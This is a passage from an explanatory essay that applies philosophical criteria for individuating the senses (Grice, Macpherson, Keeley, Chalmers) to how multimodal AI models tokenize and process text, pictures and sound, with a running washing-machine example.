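# Whether a multimodal AI model has several senses or one input channel

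## What it means to count a model's senses

A multimodal AI model accepts more than one form of input, most often text, pictures and sound. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what separates one sense from another and how many senses an animal has, and the same questions apply to these models. Their pictures and sound seem similar to what animals see and hear, but many models convert all of it into one sequence that a single network processes. Such a model might have several senses or a single input channel that carries several kinds of data, depending on what counts as a sense and how one counts them.

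Suppose the owner of a rattling washing machine sends a model a photo of the machine, a recording of the rattle, and a typed question: "Which part is making this noise?" One network processes all of this as a single sequence and produces the answer that the drum bearing has probably worn out. How many senses did the model use? The answer could be one, because one network processed one sequence, or three, because the user sent three kinds of input. A human repairer would have used two, sight for the photo and the question and hearing for the recording. Someone else might say the model used none, because the network only ever receives numbers.

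Google's *Gemma 4 12B The Developer Guide*, which introduces a model that anyone can download, includes a longer exchange of this form. Google staff gave the model about five minutes of a recorded keynote speech, as one video frame per second plus the soundtrack, and typed "what happens when the man takes a selfie?" The model answered that the man was not really taking a selfie but acting out what another Google product could do with one.

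### Tokens, embeddings and the backbone

A token is one unit of a model's input sequence. In text, tokens are mostly words and pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the pieces are needed because new words keep turning up as one collects more text, so no list of whole words is ever complete. A fixed list of pieces can spell out even words that were absent from the model's training text. For pictures and sound, a token stands for a patch of the picture or a short slice of the sound. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, gives the rates as about four characters of text per token, 258 tokens for a picture of up to 384 pixels a side, and 32 tokens for each second of sound. At those rates, the washing-machine message comes to 258 tokens of picture, 320 of sound and about 8 of typed text.

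A network computes with numbers, so each token enters it as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. For a piece of text, the model looks the list up in a table it learned in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) puts that model family's vocabulary at 262,000 entries. For a patch of picture or a slice of sound, the model computes the list, and designs differ a good deal in how much computation they use. Within one model, though, all the lists have the same length. In Gemma 4 12B, the model from Google's keynote example, each list has 3,840 numbers, whether the token began as pixels, sound or letters (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026).

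The backbone is the shared network that receives the whole sequence. In these models it is a transformer, a stack of layers that each revise a token's list of numbers using other tokens' lists. The same layers handle every token, so the numbers that stand for the rattle can affect what the model does with the word "noise". Xie and Alanwar (2026) observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that most multimodal systems convert images, sound and even robot actions into tokens before a language backbone processes them.

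A common format does not by itself show that a model has only one input channel. Matthen's *The Individuation of the Senses* describes the first cells in any sensory system as transducers, which convert incoming energy into neural pulses. Eyes and ears both deliver pulses, and nobody infers from this that people have only one sense. The comparison has a limit, since separate nerves carry those pulses to partly separate regions of the brain, while a model's backbone applies the same layers to all inputs. How much that difference matters depends on what makes senses distinct.

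### Four criteria for telling senses apart

The standard list of tests comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In Grice's *Some Remarks about the Senses* (1962), he imagined someone claiming that certain creatures have a sense unlike any of ours, and asked how a sceptic could resist the claim while accepting the facts. The sceptic might deny that the creatures' faculty is perception at all. Or the sceptic might grant that it is perception, but by a familiar sense that happens to work through an unfamiliar organ. To assess that second reply one needs to know what separates the senses from each other, and Grice offered four "seemingly independent ideas". In current terms they are these:

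- Representational content: senses differ in the features of the world they make us aware of. Sight tells us about colours and shapes, hearing about loudness and pitch.
- Phenomenal character: senses differ in what it is like to use them. Seeing and smelling feel different, quite apart from the different things we learn by them.
- Proximal stimulus: senses differ in the physical thing that acts directly on the organ, such as light on the retina.
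- Dedicated organ: senses differ in the equipment that exists to take in each kind of stimulus. Grice included the way the organ connects to the brain.

For ordinary human sight, hearing and touch, all four give the same division. The table follows one in Macpherson (2010), in *Taxonomising the senses*.

| Criterion | Sight | Hearing | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal stimulus | Electromagnetic waves | Pressure waves in air, water or another medium | Mechanical pressure and temperature |
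| Dedicated organ | Eyes, particularly the retina | Ears, particularly the cochlea | Skin, or receptors in it |
| Representational content | Colour, shape and movement at a distance, in front of the eyes | Sounds, volume and pitch; objects being struck or vibrating, all around the body | Temperature, pressure, shape and movement at the body's surface |
| Phenomenal character | Visual experiences | Auditory experiences | Tactile experiences |

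The bottom row is less informative than the others, because describing the character of sight as "visual experiences" only names it. Macpherson points out that when people try to describe it better, they almost always describe what the experience was an experience of, which is its representational content. Grice suspected the reverse, that the content criterion turns into the character criterion when worked out in detail. So the four criteria may not be fully independent, and agreement between two of them about a case may be weaker evidence than it seems.

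Outside ordinary human cases, the criteria often conflict. A bat catches moths by the echoes of its own calls. The stimulus is a pressure wave and the organ is an ear, so by those criteria the bat hears, but it detects the size, shape and position of distant solid objects, which we use sight for. Grice thought it likely that no single criterion is essential, but he didn't say how to weigh them. Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, finds it unclear whether Grice was describing how we distinguish senses or recommending how we should. Nearly sixty years after Grice's paper, O'Callaghan (2021) wrote that we still lack a satisfactory account of what individuates the senses, though there are plenty of candidates. Since the criteria conflict even for bats, if they also conflict for an AI model, that may reveal as much about the criteria as about the model.

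### Three questions inside one

"How many senses does it have?" combines several separate questions. In *The Space of Sensory Modalities*, Macpherson distinguishes three: what makes something a sense at all, as opposed to an arm or an artery; when there is one sense and when there are several; and which kind of sense a given sense is. Matthen uses two: what sort of faculty counts as a sense, and by what principle we tell senses apart. Macpherson's finer division is more useful for AI models because each of her questions bears on a different part of the washing-machine case. The typed words raise the first question, because it is not obvious that receiving text is sensing anything. The photo and the recording raise the second, because one backbone handles both. Even the photo alone raises the third, because a model might have a sense that takes in pictures without that sense being sight.

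The second question is hard to answer even about human senses. Most people think of touch as one sense. Plato counted three, for pressure, temperature and pain, because they feel different. Some modern scientists also count three, but because the skin has distinct receptors for each.

Macpherson separates the second question from the third by describing an imaginary creature called Four-Eyes, which is much like a human but has two pairs of eyes, one above the other. All four eyes might contribute to one sense of sight, as our two eyes do, or each pair might serve its own visual sense. In the second case, if Four-Eyes has no other senses, it has one kind of sense but two particular senses of that kind. So knowing that sight is its only kind of sense does not tell us whether it has one sense or two.

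Real animals pose the same problem. Pit vipers have eyes and also facial pits that detect infrared radiation. Signals from both reach the brain's optic tectum, where some neurons respond to only one source, some to either, and some only to both together. Macpherson thinks the overlap may be large enough to tempt us to treat the eyes and pits as organs of a single sense. In discussing bats, she also allows that a creature might both see and hear with one organ. Neither shared machinery nor separate organs are enough on their own to determine how many senses a creature has.

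Grice's criteria were made for distinguishing kinds of senses, and much of the philosophical work on the senses has addressed that question. Macpherson's 2010 paper largely sets aside the counting of particular senses. The criteria still help somewhat with counting, because a model with one faculty that is a form of sight and another that is a form of hearing has at least two senses. But this inference assumes that there are two faculties, and a defender of the single channel will object that there may be only one, of a mixed and unfamiliar kind, which responds to both pictures and sounds. Answering that objection requires examining how the model handles its inputs, not just listing the inputs it accepts.

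### "Modality" and "token"

The word "multimodal" does not settle how many senses a model has. Philosophers and psychologists use "modality" to mean a sense, but engineers usually mean something else. *Multi-modal Machine Learning in Engineering Design* (2023) defines a modality in machine learning as "a certain data format", and its examples of common modalities include electrocardiograms and skin conductance alongside language and pictures. A program that reads heart tracings and doctors' notes is multimodal in this usage, but it would be odd to say it has two senses because of its file formats. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) stays closer to the older meaning, defining a modality as a way in which a natural phenomenon is "perceived or expressed". But its modalities range from raw recordings to abstractions such as the intensity of a sentiment, which nobody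 would call a sense.

*What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) illustrates the mismatch with a sentence in a text file and a screenshot of the same sentence. A person reads both by sight, so a definition based on human senses counts them as one modality. A program needs quite different processing to extract the sentence from each, so a definition based on encoding counts them as two. But the encoding definition would also count one photo saved as a PNG and as a JPEG as two modalities. The paper therefore defines modality relative to a task. A task is multimodal if its inputs or outputs have different representations, or if they consist of different basic units of information, with no one-to-one mapping between them. That may be a good definition for engineers, but it can't be used to count senses, because a model's modalities would change with its tasks, whereas a person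 doesn't lose her hearing when she does a crossword. "Input type" is a safer label for engineering categories such as text, image or audio.

"Token" also has two meanings, and they are more confusing because both appear in discussions of this subject. Philosophers, following C. S. Peirce, use the word for a single instance of a general type. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" It contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. Macpherson uses this meaning when she asks how many "token senses" Four-Eyes has. Engineers mean a unit of a model's input, and Jurafsky and Martin now try to reserve the word for the output of the procedure that cuts text into pieces, with "instance" for the older meaning. Someone who mixed the two could correctly write that a model has one token sense of sight and receives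 258 tokens through it. It is better to use "token" only with the engineers' meaning, and to distinguish a kind of sense, such as sight, from a particular sense, such as one creature's sight.

### The order of judgement

The first step in judging a model is to trace its input. The washing-machine photo is light when it reaches the camera, a file when it leaves the phone, and a row of embeddings when it enters the backbone. We have to decide where along that path the model begins before we can identify its proximal stimulus or the parts that could be its sense organs.

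The next step is to ask whether each input is a sense at all. This has to come before the four criteria, because they are ways of distinguishing senses from one another and would sort things that aren't senses just as readily. The step after that is to apply each criterion separately, and it helps to keep a clear result on one from influencing judgments about the others. Three of the criteria can be applied without deciding whether the model is conscious. Representational content is one of these, because Macpherson states it so that it covers information in brain states as well as in experiences. The fourth, phenomenal character, compares experiences, so it can't be applied to a model that has none.

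The last step is to combine the results into a count. If the criteria conflict, one can rank them and go by the most important one. Or one can follow Macpherson, who gives up the idea that every sense must belong to one of a few separate kinds and records where each sense falls on all four criteria.

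## Tracing how pictures, sounds and words enter the model

Typed words have the simplest route into a model. A tokenizer splits them into pieces called tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one. Pictures and sounds have no letters to split, so engineers handle them in three main ways. They pass the picture or sound through a separate trained network, project the raw pixels or sound samples straight into the backbone, or replace them with numbered codes that share a vocabulary with the words. Current models include examples of all three, and the choice affects how much of the model serves only one type of input.

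### Separate encoders

An encoder is a network that turns pictures or sound into embeddings before the backbone receives them. LLaVA, from 2023, is the standard early example. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes its successor, LLaVA-1.5, as directly connecting a large language model to CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. Most multimodal models still follow this plan, according to Harwath and colleagues. Engineers train an encoder and a language model separately, then join them with a connector. The connector is often only a linear projection, which computes each output number as a weighted sum of its input numbers. Grootendorst explains in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* that the connector is needed because the encoder's embeddings usually contain a different number of values than the backbone's.

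Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which takes text, pictures and video, is a current model of this design. Its encoder cuts a picture into patches, each 16 pixels a side in the smallest version, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). The encoder then compares the patches with each other in 24 layers of its own. A small network, the merger, combines each two-by-two square of patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). One token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a 512-by-512 version of the washing-machine photo would take 256 tokens.

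Those tokens join the typed words in one sequence at the start of the backbone. Qwen3-VL also takes intermediate results from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the picture tokens inside the backbone's first three layers. A picture therefore enters the backbone at several points, while words enter only at the start.

The Qwen team started with an existing picture encoder, SigLIP-2, and an existing language model. They first trained only the merger between the two, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, which adapted the encoder to this language model.

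Qwen3-VL can't process sound, so the rattle requires a model like Qwen3.5-Omni, which has separate encoders for pictures and sound. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says that the team trained the sound encoder on 40 million hours of audio and that it produces 6.25 embeddings per second, so a ten-second rattle becomes about 63 tokens. The photo and the recording pass through separate networks and are first combined in the backbone.

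### Raw patches and raw sound

An encoder-free model skips the separate network. Harwath and colleagues name Fuyu-8B (2023) as an early example that handled pictures and text. They count Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open models to take in text, pictures and sound this way. The motive was partly practical. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says that separate encoders slow a model's response and use more memory.

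In Gemma 4 12B, each picture patch is 48 pixels square and has three colour values per pixel, or 6,912 numbers in total. A single linear projection turns these into an embedding of 3,840 numbers. As Grootendorst points out, nothing at this stage compares one patch with another, so the projection cannot recognise an object, such as a door, that spans several patches. The projection also receives no information about where a patch was in the picture, so the model has two tables of position embeddings, one for columns and one for rows. For a patch in column 2 and row 1, the model adds the column table's entry for 2 and the row table's entry for 1 to the patch's embedding.

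The projection has about 26.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the two tables have about 8.6 million. The total matches the 35 million that Google DeepMind reports for the whole picture module. The larger Gemma 4 models use a picture encoder with 550 million parameters. Users can choose one of five limits on the number of tokens per picture, from 70 to 1,120.

Sound is simpler still. The recording consists of 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, which the model cuts into 40-millisecond slices of 640 measurements each. Another linear projection turns each slice into an embedding, giving 25 tokens a second, or 250 for the rattle. The model has no table of positions for sound, because the order of the tokens already gives the order in time.

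In Gemma 4 12B, the backbone does the work that an encoder used to do. Harwath and colleagues found that roughly the first 12 of its 48 layers process pictures and sound almost independently of the other inputs, although they use the same parameters for all inputs. Whether those layers resemble a sense organ depends on how "sense organ" is defined, but the finding means that a shared part of the model can still process different kinds of input separately.

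Removing the encoder also seems to lower performance only slightly. On InfographicVQA, a test of questions about charts and posters, Google DeepMind reports 88.4 for the 12B model and 89.3 for the larger 26B model, which has an encoder. Counting senses by the number of networks in front of the backbone would therefore give different answers for two models that read posters about equally well.

### One vocabulary of codes

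The remaining design turns pictures and sound into something more like words. A trained tokenizer holds a fixed list of codes and replaces each patch of picture or slice of sound with the number of the code that fits it best. Chameleon (2024) and Emu3 are the usual forerunners. Their approach is also the basis of Apertus 1.5, an open model from a project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe how the team extended an older text-only model by adding entries to its vocabulary:

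| Block of the vocabulary | Entries | Entry numbers, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 131,072 | 0 to 131,071 |
| Reserved slots, including markers | 200 | 131,072 to 131,271 |
| Image codes | 131,072 | 131,272 to 262,343 |
| Audio codes | 4,096 | 262,344 to 266,439 |
| Total | 266,440 | |

The sizes of these blocks limit how much information one token can carry. A choice among 131,072 alternatives carries at most 17 bits, since 2^17 is 131,072, and a choice among 4,096 carries at most 12. The average is lower when some codes turn up more often than others, because a common code is less informative than a rare one.

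The picture tokenizer assigns one code to each block of 16 by 16 pixels. A 512-by-512 photo becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, which is 1,024 tokens and at most 17,408 bits, or about two kilobytes. The raw pixels take up about 6.3 million bits, roughly 360 times as many. The sound tokenizer takes audio sampled 24,000 times a second and assigns one code to every 600 samples, which makes 40 tokens and at most 480 bits per second. The ten-second rattle becomes 400 tokens, or at most 600 bytes.

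Compression this heavy loses information. The team took its picture tokenizer from Emu3.5, the successor to Emu3, and compared the two models' tokenizers by converting 350 images to codes and back. Emu3.5's needed a quarter as many tokens but restored the images less faithfully, especially fine detail and printed text. Xu and colleagues think this is probably why Apertus 1.5 trails other open models at reading text in pictures. For sound, they rescale every recording to the same peak level before converting it, so the codes don't record how loud the original was overall. A model that received only these codes might miss the part number on the machine's label, and it couldn't distinguish a quiet recording of the rattle from a loud one.

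A code's number is only a label, so image codes 5,000 and 5,001 need not look alike. The Apertus team gave the new codes random embeddings at the start, so the backbone had to learn what each one stands for from the tokens around it. Xu and colleagues compare a picture in this form to a document in an unfamiliar language.

A model can learn to predict codes exactly as it predicts words, which is an advantage over continuous embeddings. A language model scores every entry in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next, and training raises the score of the entry that actually followed. When the vocabulary includes image codes, the model can learn to predict the 501st code of a picture from the first 500. In the first stage of its added training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model did this with pictures without captions and recordings without transcripts, alongside ordinary text. The stage included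 367 billion picture tokens and 110 billion sound tokens.

From the second stage on, the team paired pictures with captions and speech with transcripts, and trained the model to predict only the text. Before release, they deleted the part of the output layer that scored image codes, audio codes and reserved slots. The released model can therefore take in all 266,440 entries but produce only the 131,072 text entries.

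Training a model to predict pictures can help it understand them, even if it will never be able to draw them, provided this training stops before the model starts learning to connect pictures with words. Xu and colleagues report a controlled study of this on a smaller model. Training it to predict image codes before the stage with paired pictures and text raised its later score on one test of questions about pictures from 0.50 to 0.54, and on a test with scanned documents from 0.67 to 0.71. But when the researchers gave image and text tokens equal weight during the paired stage, the model did much worse at understanding images.

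### Encoders inside tokenizers

Xu and colleagues correctly say that no picture or sound encoder runs as part of the Apertus backbone. But a tokenizer must convert a new photo into codes before the backbone can use it, and that tokenizer is a trained network with its own encoder. Whether the tokenizer counts as part of the model is a matter of definition.

Tokenizers differ a lot in how much understanding they contain. The one for pictures in Apertus 1.5 learned only to reproduce pixels. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan whose tokenizers do much more. Its sound tokenizer begins with the encoder from Whisper, a speech-recognition system. It then reduces the number of time steps by a factor of four and converts what remains into codes at eight levels. At the first level it picks the code closest to the encoder's output. At each later level it picks the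 code closest to whatever the earlier choices failed to capture. If r₀ is the encoder's output after a projection, the steps at level l are:

qₗ = the code vector closest to rₗ₋₁

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ − qₗ

The sum q₁ + q₂ + … + q₈ then approximates r₀. Each second of sound produces 12.5 such groups of eight codes, and each group enters the backbone as one token. While training this tokenizer, Meituan also fed its codes to a language model and gave that model tasks about the sound, so that the codes would capture what someone said as well as how it sounded.

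The picture side is similar. It starts from an encoder already trained on pictures paired with text, and it uses eight levels of 16,384 codes each. Each level adds at most 14 bits, so one picture token can carry up to 112 bits, compared with 17 in Apertus 1.5.

In LongCat-Next, the encoders only determine which codes stand for a given sound or image patch, and their output is not passed to the backbone. The embeddings for those codes start out random, as in Apertus 1.5, and the backbone learns them together with the embeddings for words. Every token then goes through the same layers. It is therefore accurate to say that the backbone receives a single stream of codes, and also that speech is first processed by a specialised network.

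Some models combine the designs. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, gives its backbone both continuous embeddings from encoders and discrete codes from tokenizers, which also contain trained encoders. A second of sound arrives as both 25 embeddings and 25 codes. If every route counted as a sense, this model would have two senses for sound and two for pictures, which seems too many. The number of tokens is no better as a guide. A second of sound takes 6.25 tokens in Qwen3.5-Omni, 12.5 in LongCat-Next, 25 in Gemma 4 12B and 40 in Apertus 1.5, but the higher count doesn't imply that Apertus 1.5 hears more.

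### Late, mid and early fusion

Engineers often classify these models by the point at which different inputs come together, which they call fusion. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, give a formula for each class. The formula for late fusion is:

F = G(LLM(P₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Pₙ(Eₙ(mₙ))))

Here F is the whole system and m₁ to mₙ are its inputs, such as the photo, the recording and the question. Each E is an encoder for one input type, and each P is the projection that fits the encoder's output to the language model, LLM. G is an output part added at the end. For typed words, E and P together can stand for the lookup in the embedding table. An and colleagues put LLaVA in this class.

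The formula for early fusion is much shorter:

F = Transformer(T(m₁) ∪ … ∪ T(mₙ))

T is an operation that turns any input into tokens in one common space, and ∪ joins the results. Chameleon is one of their examples. Between the two classes they place mid-fusion:

F = Backbone(C(E₁(m₁), …, Eₙ(mₙ)))

C is an operation that aligns the encoders' outputs or feeds them into deeper layers of the backbone. Qwen3-VL falls under C because pictures have a second route into the model.

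The early-fusion formula applies the same T to every input, but T stands for a different procedure for each input type, so the formula doesn't prove that a model has one input channel. For sound in LongCat-Next, T(m) amounts to Q(E(m)), where E includes the Whisper encoder and Q chooses the codes. With that substitution, the formula closely resembles the one for late fusion. LongCat-Next also fits the formula better than it fits the accompanying description. An and colleagues say that early fusion bypasses independent, frozen encoders, but LongCat-Next keeps its picture encoder frozen inside the tokenizer. The formula's union sign is also imprecise, because a union of sets has no order, while a transformer receives a sequence in which order matters.

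*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) classifies models differently, using "late fusion" for any model whose encoders map other inputs into the space of word embeddings. That would seem to include Qwen3-VL. The survey also describes "delegated" perception, in which a separate tool first turns the picture or sound into text. Such a tool might turn the washing-machine photo into the sentence "a white front-loading machine with its door open", so the backbone would receive only words even though the user sent a photo. Tracing the actual steps is therefore more informative than relying on a fusion label.

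### What still marks a token's source

Tokens still carry signs of their source after they are combined into one sequence. The clearest sign is the block of the vocabulary each token belongs to. In Apertus 1.5, entry number 200,000 can only be an image code, and a short program could use the entry numbers to sort a whole sequence by source without error. But the backbone works with the embedding in each entry's row of the table, not the entry number, so it has to learn from training that certain rows represent image content.

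Markers identify the source of an input more directly. In Apertus 1.5, a picture begins with a start marker and its dimensions, has a marker between rows of codes, and finishes with an end marker. Sound has start and end markers in both Apertus 1.5 and LongCat-Next. Markers may also store information from the inputs they separate. Harwath and colleagues compared how Inkling-Small, a version of Inkling, represents its tokens when it processes picture, sound and text together and when it processes them separately. The tokens for the picture, the sound and the question stayed much the same through all the layers, but the tokens at the boundaries between them changed sharply after layer 12. This suggests that the model mainly uses the boundary tokens to store what it has combined from different inputs.

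Position coding, which gives the backbone each token's position, can also differ by source. *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains the scheme in Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL. Every token has three position values, for time, height and width. For words the three are always equal, so the scheme reduces to ordinary counting along a line, while the tokens of a picture vary in their height and width values. Gemma 4 12B instead adds row and column embeddings, and only to pictures.

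Gemma 4 12B marks which tokens are sound, even without an encoder. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) locates them by the model's identifier for audio tokens. According to Harwath and colleagues, the standard order of the model's inputs is text, then pictures, then sound. Each token can draw only on tokens before it, so the photo can affect how the model processes the rattle, but not the other way around.

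Sometimes a token's apparent source is misleading. For video, Qwen3-VL puts the time of each group of frames into the sequence as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds". These tokens look exactly like text the user typed, but they carry information about the video.

Someone who thinks the model has a single channel can accept all of this, since one channel can carry inputs marked as different kinds, but someone who thinks it has several senses can reply that the model processes those inputs differently once they have entered. Going through the steps in order and noting what the different kinds of input share at each one helps show what the two sides disagree about in a given model.

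| Step | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 12B | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting up the input | Separate for pictures and words | Separate for pictures, sound and words | Separate for pictures, sound and words |
| Trained processing before the backbone | Separate: an encoder and mergers for pictures, a table for words | Separate but slight: one projection each for pictures and sound, a table for words | Separate: a trained tokenizer each for pictures and sound |
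| Form on arrival | Shared embedding length | Shared embedding length | Shared vocabulary and embedding table, with separate rows |
| Position coding | Shared scheme with values for time, height and width | Shared order, plus row and column embeddings for pictures only | Shared order, plus row markers for pictures |
| Point of entry | Shared first layer, with extra picture input in the first three layers | Shared | Shared |
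| Backbone | Shared | Shared parameters, with largely separate processing in about the first 12 layers | Shared |
| Output | Shared: text only | Shared: text only | Shared: text only, although image and audio codes were targets early in training |

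## Deciding whether an input is a sense at all, text included

The typed question about the washing machine reaches the backbone as embeddings, just as the photo and the recording do. Whether the model senses the text too depends on how we define a sense. If any input counts, a pocket calculator has a sense for key presses, but if sensing requires experience, the model may have no senses.

### Input, experience and representation

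In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes three elements in the ordinary idea of sensing: input from the outside world, a rich kind of experience, and analog or iconic representation. An analog representation varies by degrees with what it represents, like the mercury in a thermometer. An iconic one has parts that stand for parts of the thing, like a picture. Ordinary seeing has all three elements, but any of them can be missing. Someone who imagines a washing machine has visual imagery without input, unconscious perception has input without experience, and a digital sensor takes in information without analog representation.

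Typed text clearly has the first strand. It seems to lack the third, since no part of the word "noise" stands for part of a noise, and the word doesn't change with how loud the noise is. On the second, Chalmers thinks it arguable that language models have no senses if a sense requires rich experience.

Chalmers points out that adding photos and recordings as inputs changes little, because text-only models already have inputs. Whether these inputs give a model any experience depends partly on whether it is conscious. He notes that image files are normally digital, but a file can be both digital and iconic. Each pixel has one of a limited number of values, yet the pixels at the top left stand for the top left of the scene. The model's design also matters. In Gemma 4 12B, making a patch slightly brighter changes the output of the linear projection in proportion, whereas in Apertus 1.5 the brighter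 patch either keeps its arbitrary code or gets a different one.

Chalmers argues that a being could think without ever having been able to sense. For that argument, he counts anything with at least one of the three strands as sensing, which makes text a sense. This broad definition makes his conclusion harder to establish, so it is fair to his opponents, but it isn't evidence that text belongs with sight and hearing.

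In the slides for *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), Chalmers describes a language model's text input and output as "arguably a textual sense". Two months later, in the slides for *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he says that text-only models have text inputs "but not human-style senses", and describes images and audio as "quasi-sensory". He leans less towards calling text a sense in the second talk, but the two descriptions are compatible if text is a sense unlike any that humans have.

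### A photo and its translation into text

Suppose someone translates the washing-machine photo into text and gives the text to a model that accepts nothing else. Chalmers observes that this model and a multimodal one both process sequences of binary numbers, and he expects a powerful model to handle either format about equally well. People process sight and language completely differently, so it isn't surprising that the two produce different experiences and concepts. The processing is much more alike in models, so it is unclear why the photo should give one model sensory representations while the translation gives the other none.

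The force of this puzzle depends on the translation. A caption leaves out most of the photo, so a different result would not be surprising. A complete translation would list every colour value, and a 512-by-512 photo has 786,432 of them. Written as numbers from 0 to 255, at about four characters per token, the list would take roughly 700,000 tokens, compared with 256 for the photo itself in Qwen3-VL. The model would also process the two differently, because only the photo would go through the encoder. The formats are closer in Apertus 1.5, where someone could type out the numbers of the photo's codes. Even there, the model has learned what each image code stands for, but not what the typed digits stand for.

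Chalmers considers three answers:

- Neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts.
- Text-only models can have them too, at least when they process suitable translations of image files.
- Only multimodal models have them, because text and images play different functional roles, meaning that the system uses them differently.

He leaves the question open but tentatively prefers the second answer. He suggests that text-only models process translated images so well that this might count as a sort of sensing.

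The first answer is plausible for experiences, since both models may lack them. It is less plausible for representations, because a photo can put a model into a state that is right or wrong about the machine's colour even if the model isn't conscious.

Research on what text-only models learn about appearances gives some support to Chalmers's preferred answer. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that telling such a model to "see" or "hear" brought its internal representations closer to those of networks trained on pictures or sound. But the model received no picture or sound, so this is more like imagery than perception. Chalmers's answer also concerns only text that replaces an image file, and "Which part is making this noise?" doesn't replace one. A person could therefore accept the answer and still deny that ordinary typed text is a sense.

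The third answer predicts that a model will use its inputs differently even when they carry the same kind of content. Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Tri-PvP*. They gave five models an image, a sound clip and a typed sentence that all conflicted, for example about which animal was present, and then asked a neutral question. The image was either a photo or a sentence printed on a white background, and the clip was either a real recording or a sentence in synthetic speech.

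When all three inputs were sentences, the answers from Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller relative of Gemma 4 12B, matched the sentence in the image 74.9 percent of the time, partly because the image came first. Averaged over all six orders, its answers matched the sentence in the image in 46.5 percent of cases, the typed one in 24.7 percent and the spoken one in 12.0 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni showed less bias, and 55.7 percent of its answers mentioned the conflict or included all three sentences without choosing one.

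At least in Gemma, then, how a sentence arrives affects how much influence it has. That fits the third answer, but it doesn't justify ranking text below the senses, because the spoken sentences had even less influence than the typed ones. Three senses could also play three different roles. To exclude text, the third answer needs an account of which roles are sensory, and Chalmers doesn't offer one.

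### Keeley's four conditions

The philosopher Brian Keeley proposed a more demanding definition in 2002. As Gray reports it, to have a genuine sense is to have a suitably connected organ that is "historically dedicated" to helping the creature respond to a particular class of physical energy. Keeley takes one condition from each of four sciences:

- Physics: there is an identifiable class of energy to detect, such as light or electric fields.
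- Neurobiology: the creature has an organ that is sensitive to this energy and properly connected to its nervous system.
- Behaviour: the organ helps the creature act, which excludes organs that have lost their function.
- Dedication: the organ evolved or developed to respond to this energy.

Matthen illustrates dedication with Keeley's example of a nine-volt battery. Touching the battery to the tongue causes a definite sensation, but humans have no system that evolved to extract information from electricity. Sharks do, and they use it to find prey. Sharks therefore have an electric sense and people don't, although both can detect a current.

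Keeley leaves out two of Grice's criteria, representational content and phenomenal character. According to Ross (2007), in *Common sense about qualities and senses*, Keeley wanted a concept that biologists could use for other animals, and he thought there could be senses with no felt qualities. For example, people may have a system in the nose that detects pheromones without their noticing. Keeley (2013), in *Nonhuman Animal Senses*, adds that people can report on their experiences and even train themselves to do it better, while other animals apparently can't. Biologists worked out without such reports that the star-nosed mole's fleshy nose is an organ of touch, after others had suggested an electrical or chemical sense. Because the definition doesn't depend on these reports, it can also be used for AI models.

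Ross objects that a sense can't be defined without the qualities it reveals, such as colour, and that psychologists can study these qualities without asking anyone for a report. They can train an animal to respond to one colour and measure how the response weakens as the colour changes. Enough of these measurements yield a map of how similar different colours look to the animal. Ross holds that every distinct sense must have its own range of qualities that can be mapped this way, and that the similarities must be simple. Cars don't form such a range, because they resemble each other in shape, size and other simpler respects. Text seems to fail for the same reason: "rattle" resembles "battle" in its letters and "clatter" in its meaning, but there is no further, simple way in which words are alike. Putting qualities back into the definition would therefore not help the case for a text sense.

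Keeley's conditions can be applied to a model only if design and training take the place of evolution. The text channel does well on three of the conditions. The tokenizer and embedding table exist to process text, they feed the backbone, and what the user types strongly affects what the model does. Text fails the physics condition because it has no class of energy of its own. The same sentence could come from a keyboard, a speech-recognition program or another model, and the backbone would receive the same tokens. A keyboard responds to pressure, but it passes on only which key the user pressed, and the model isn't designed or trained to detect pressure.

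Photos and recordings meet the physics condition only if the system includes a camera and a microphone. If the system begins with the files, it has no senses on Keeley's definition, because a file can exist without any light or sound having produced it. A test with conflicting inputs can't establish that a sense has lost its function, since a person who trusts her eyes over her ears still hears. Gemma 4 E4B could therefore still meet the behaviour condition for hearing, even though Piao and colleagues found that it sided with a real recording in only 0.9 percent of cases when the recording conflicted with a photo and a typed sentence.

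Gray criticises the physics condition, but his criticism does little to support counting text as a sense. A vampire bat's heat-detecting organ may respond to two classes of energy, kinetic and radiant, yet scientists count it as one sense. Gray concludes that physics alone can't separate the senses. He also allows that some reference to a physical stimulus may be necessary, and text has no such stimulus.

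### Matthen's relational definition

Matthen starts with an example that a definition of a sense should exclude, the receptors that monitor carbon dioxide in the blood. They take in information, and the body uses their signals to regulate breathing, but they aren't considered a sense, either traditionally or in science. Matthen doesn't think our lack of experience of their output is a satisfactory reason to exclude them, because perception may be unconscious, and honeybees have senses whether or not they are conscious.

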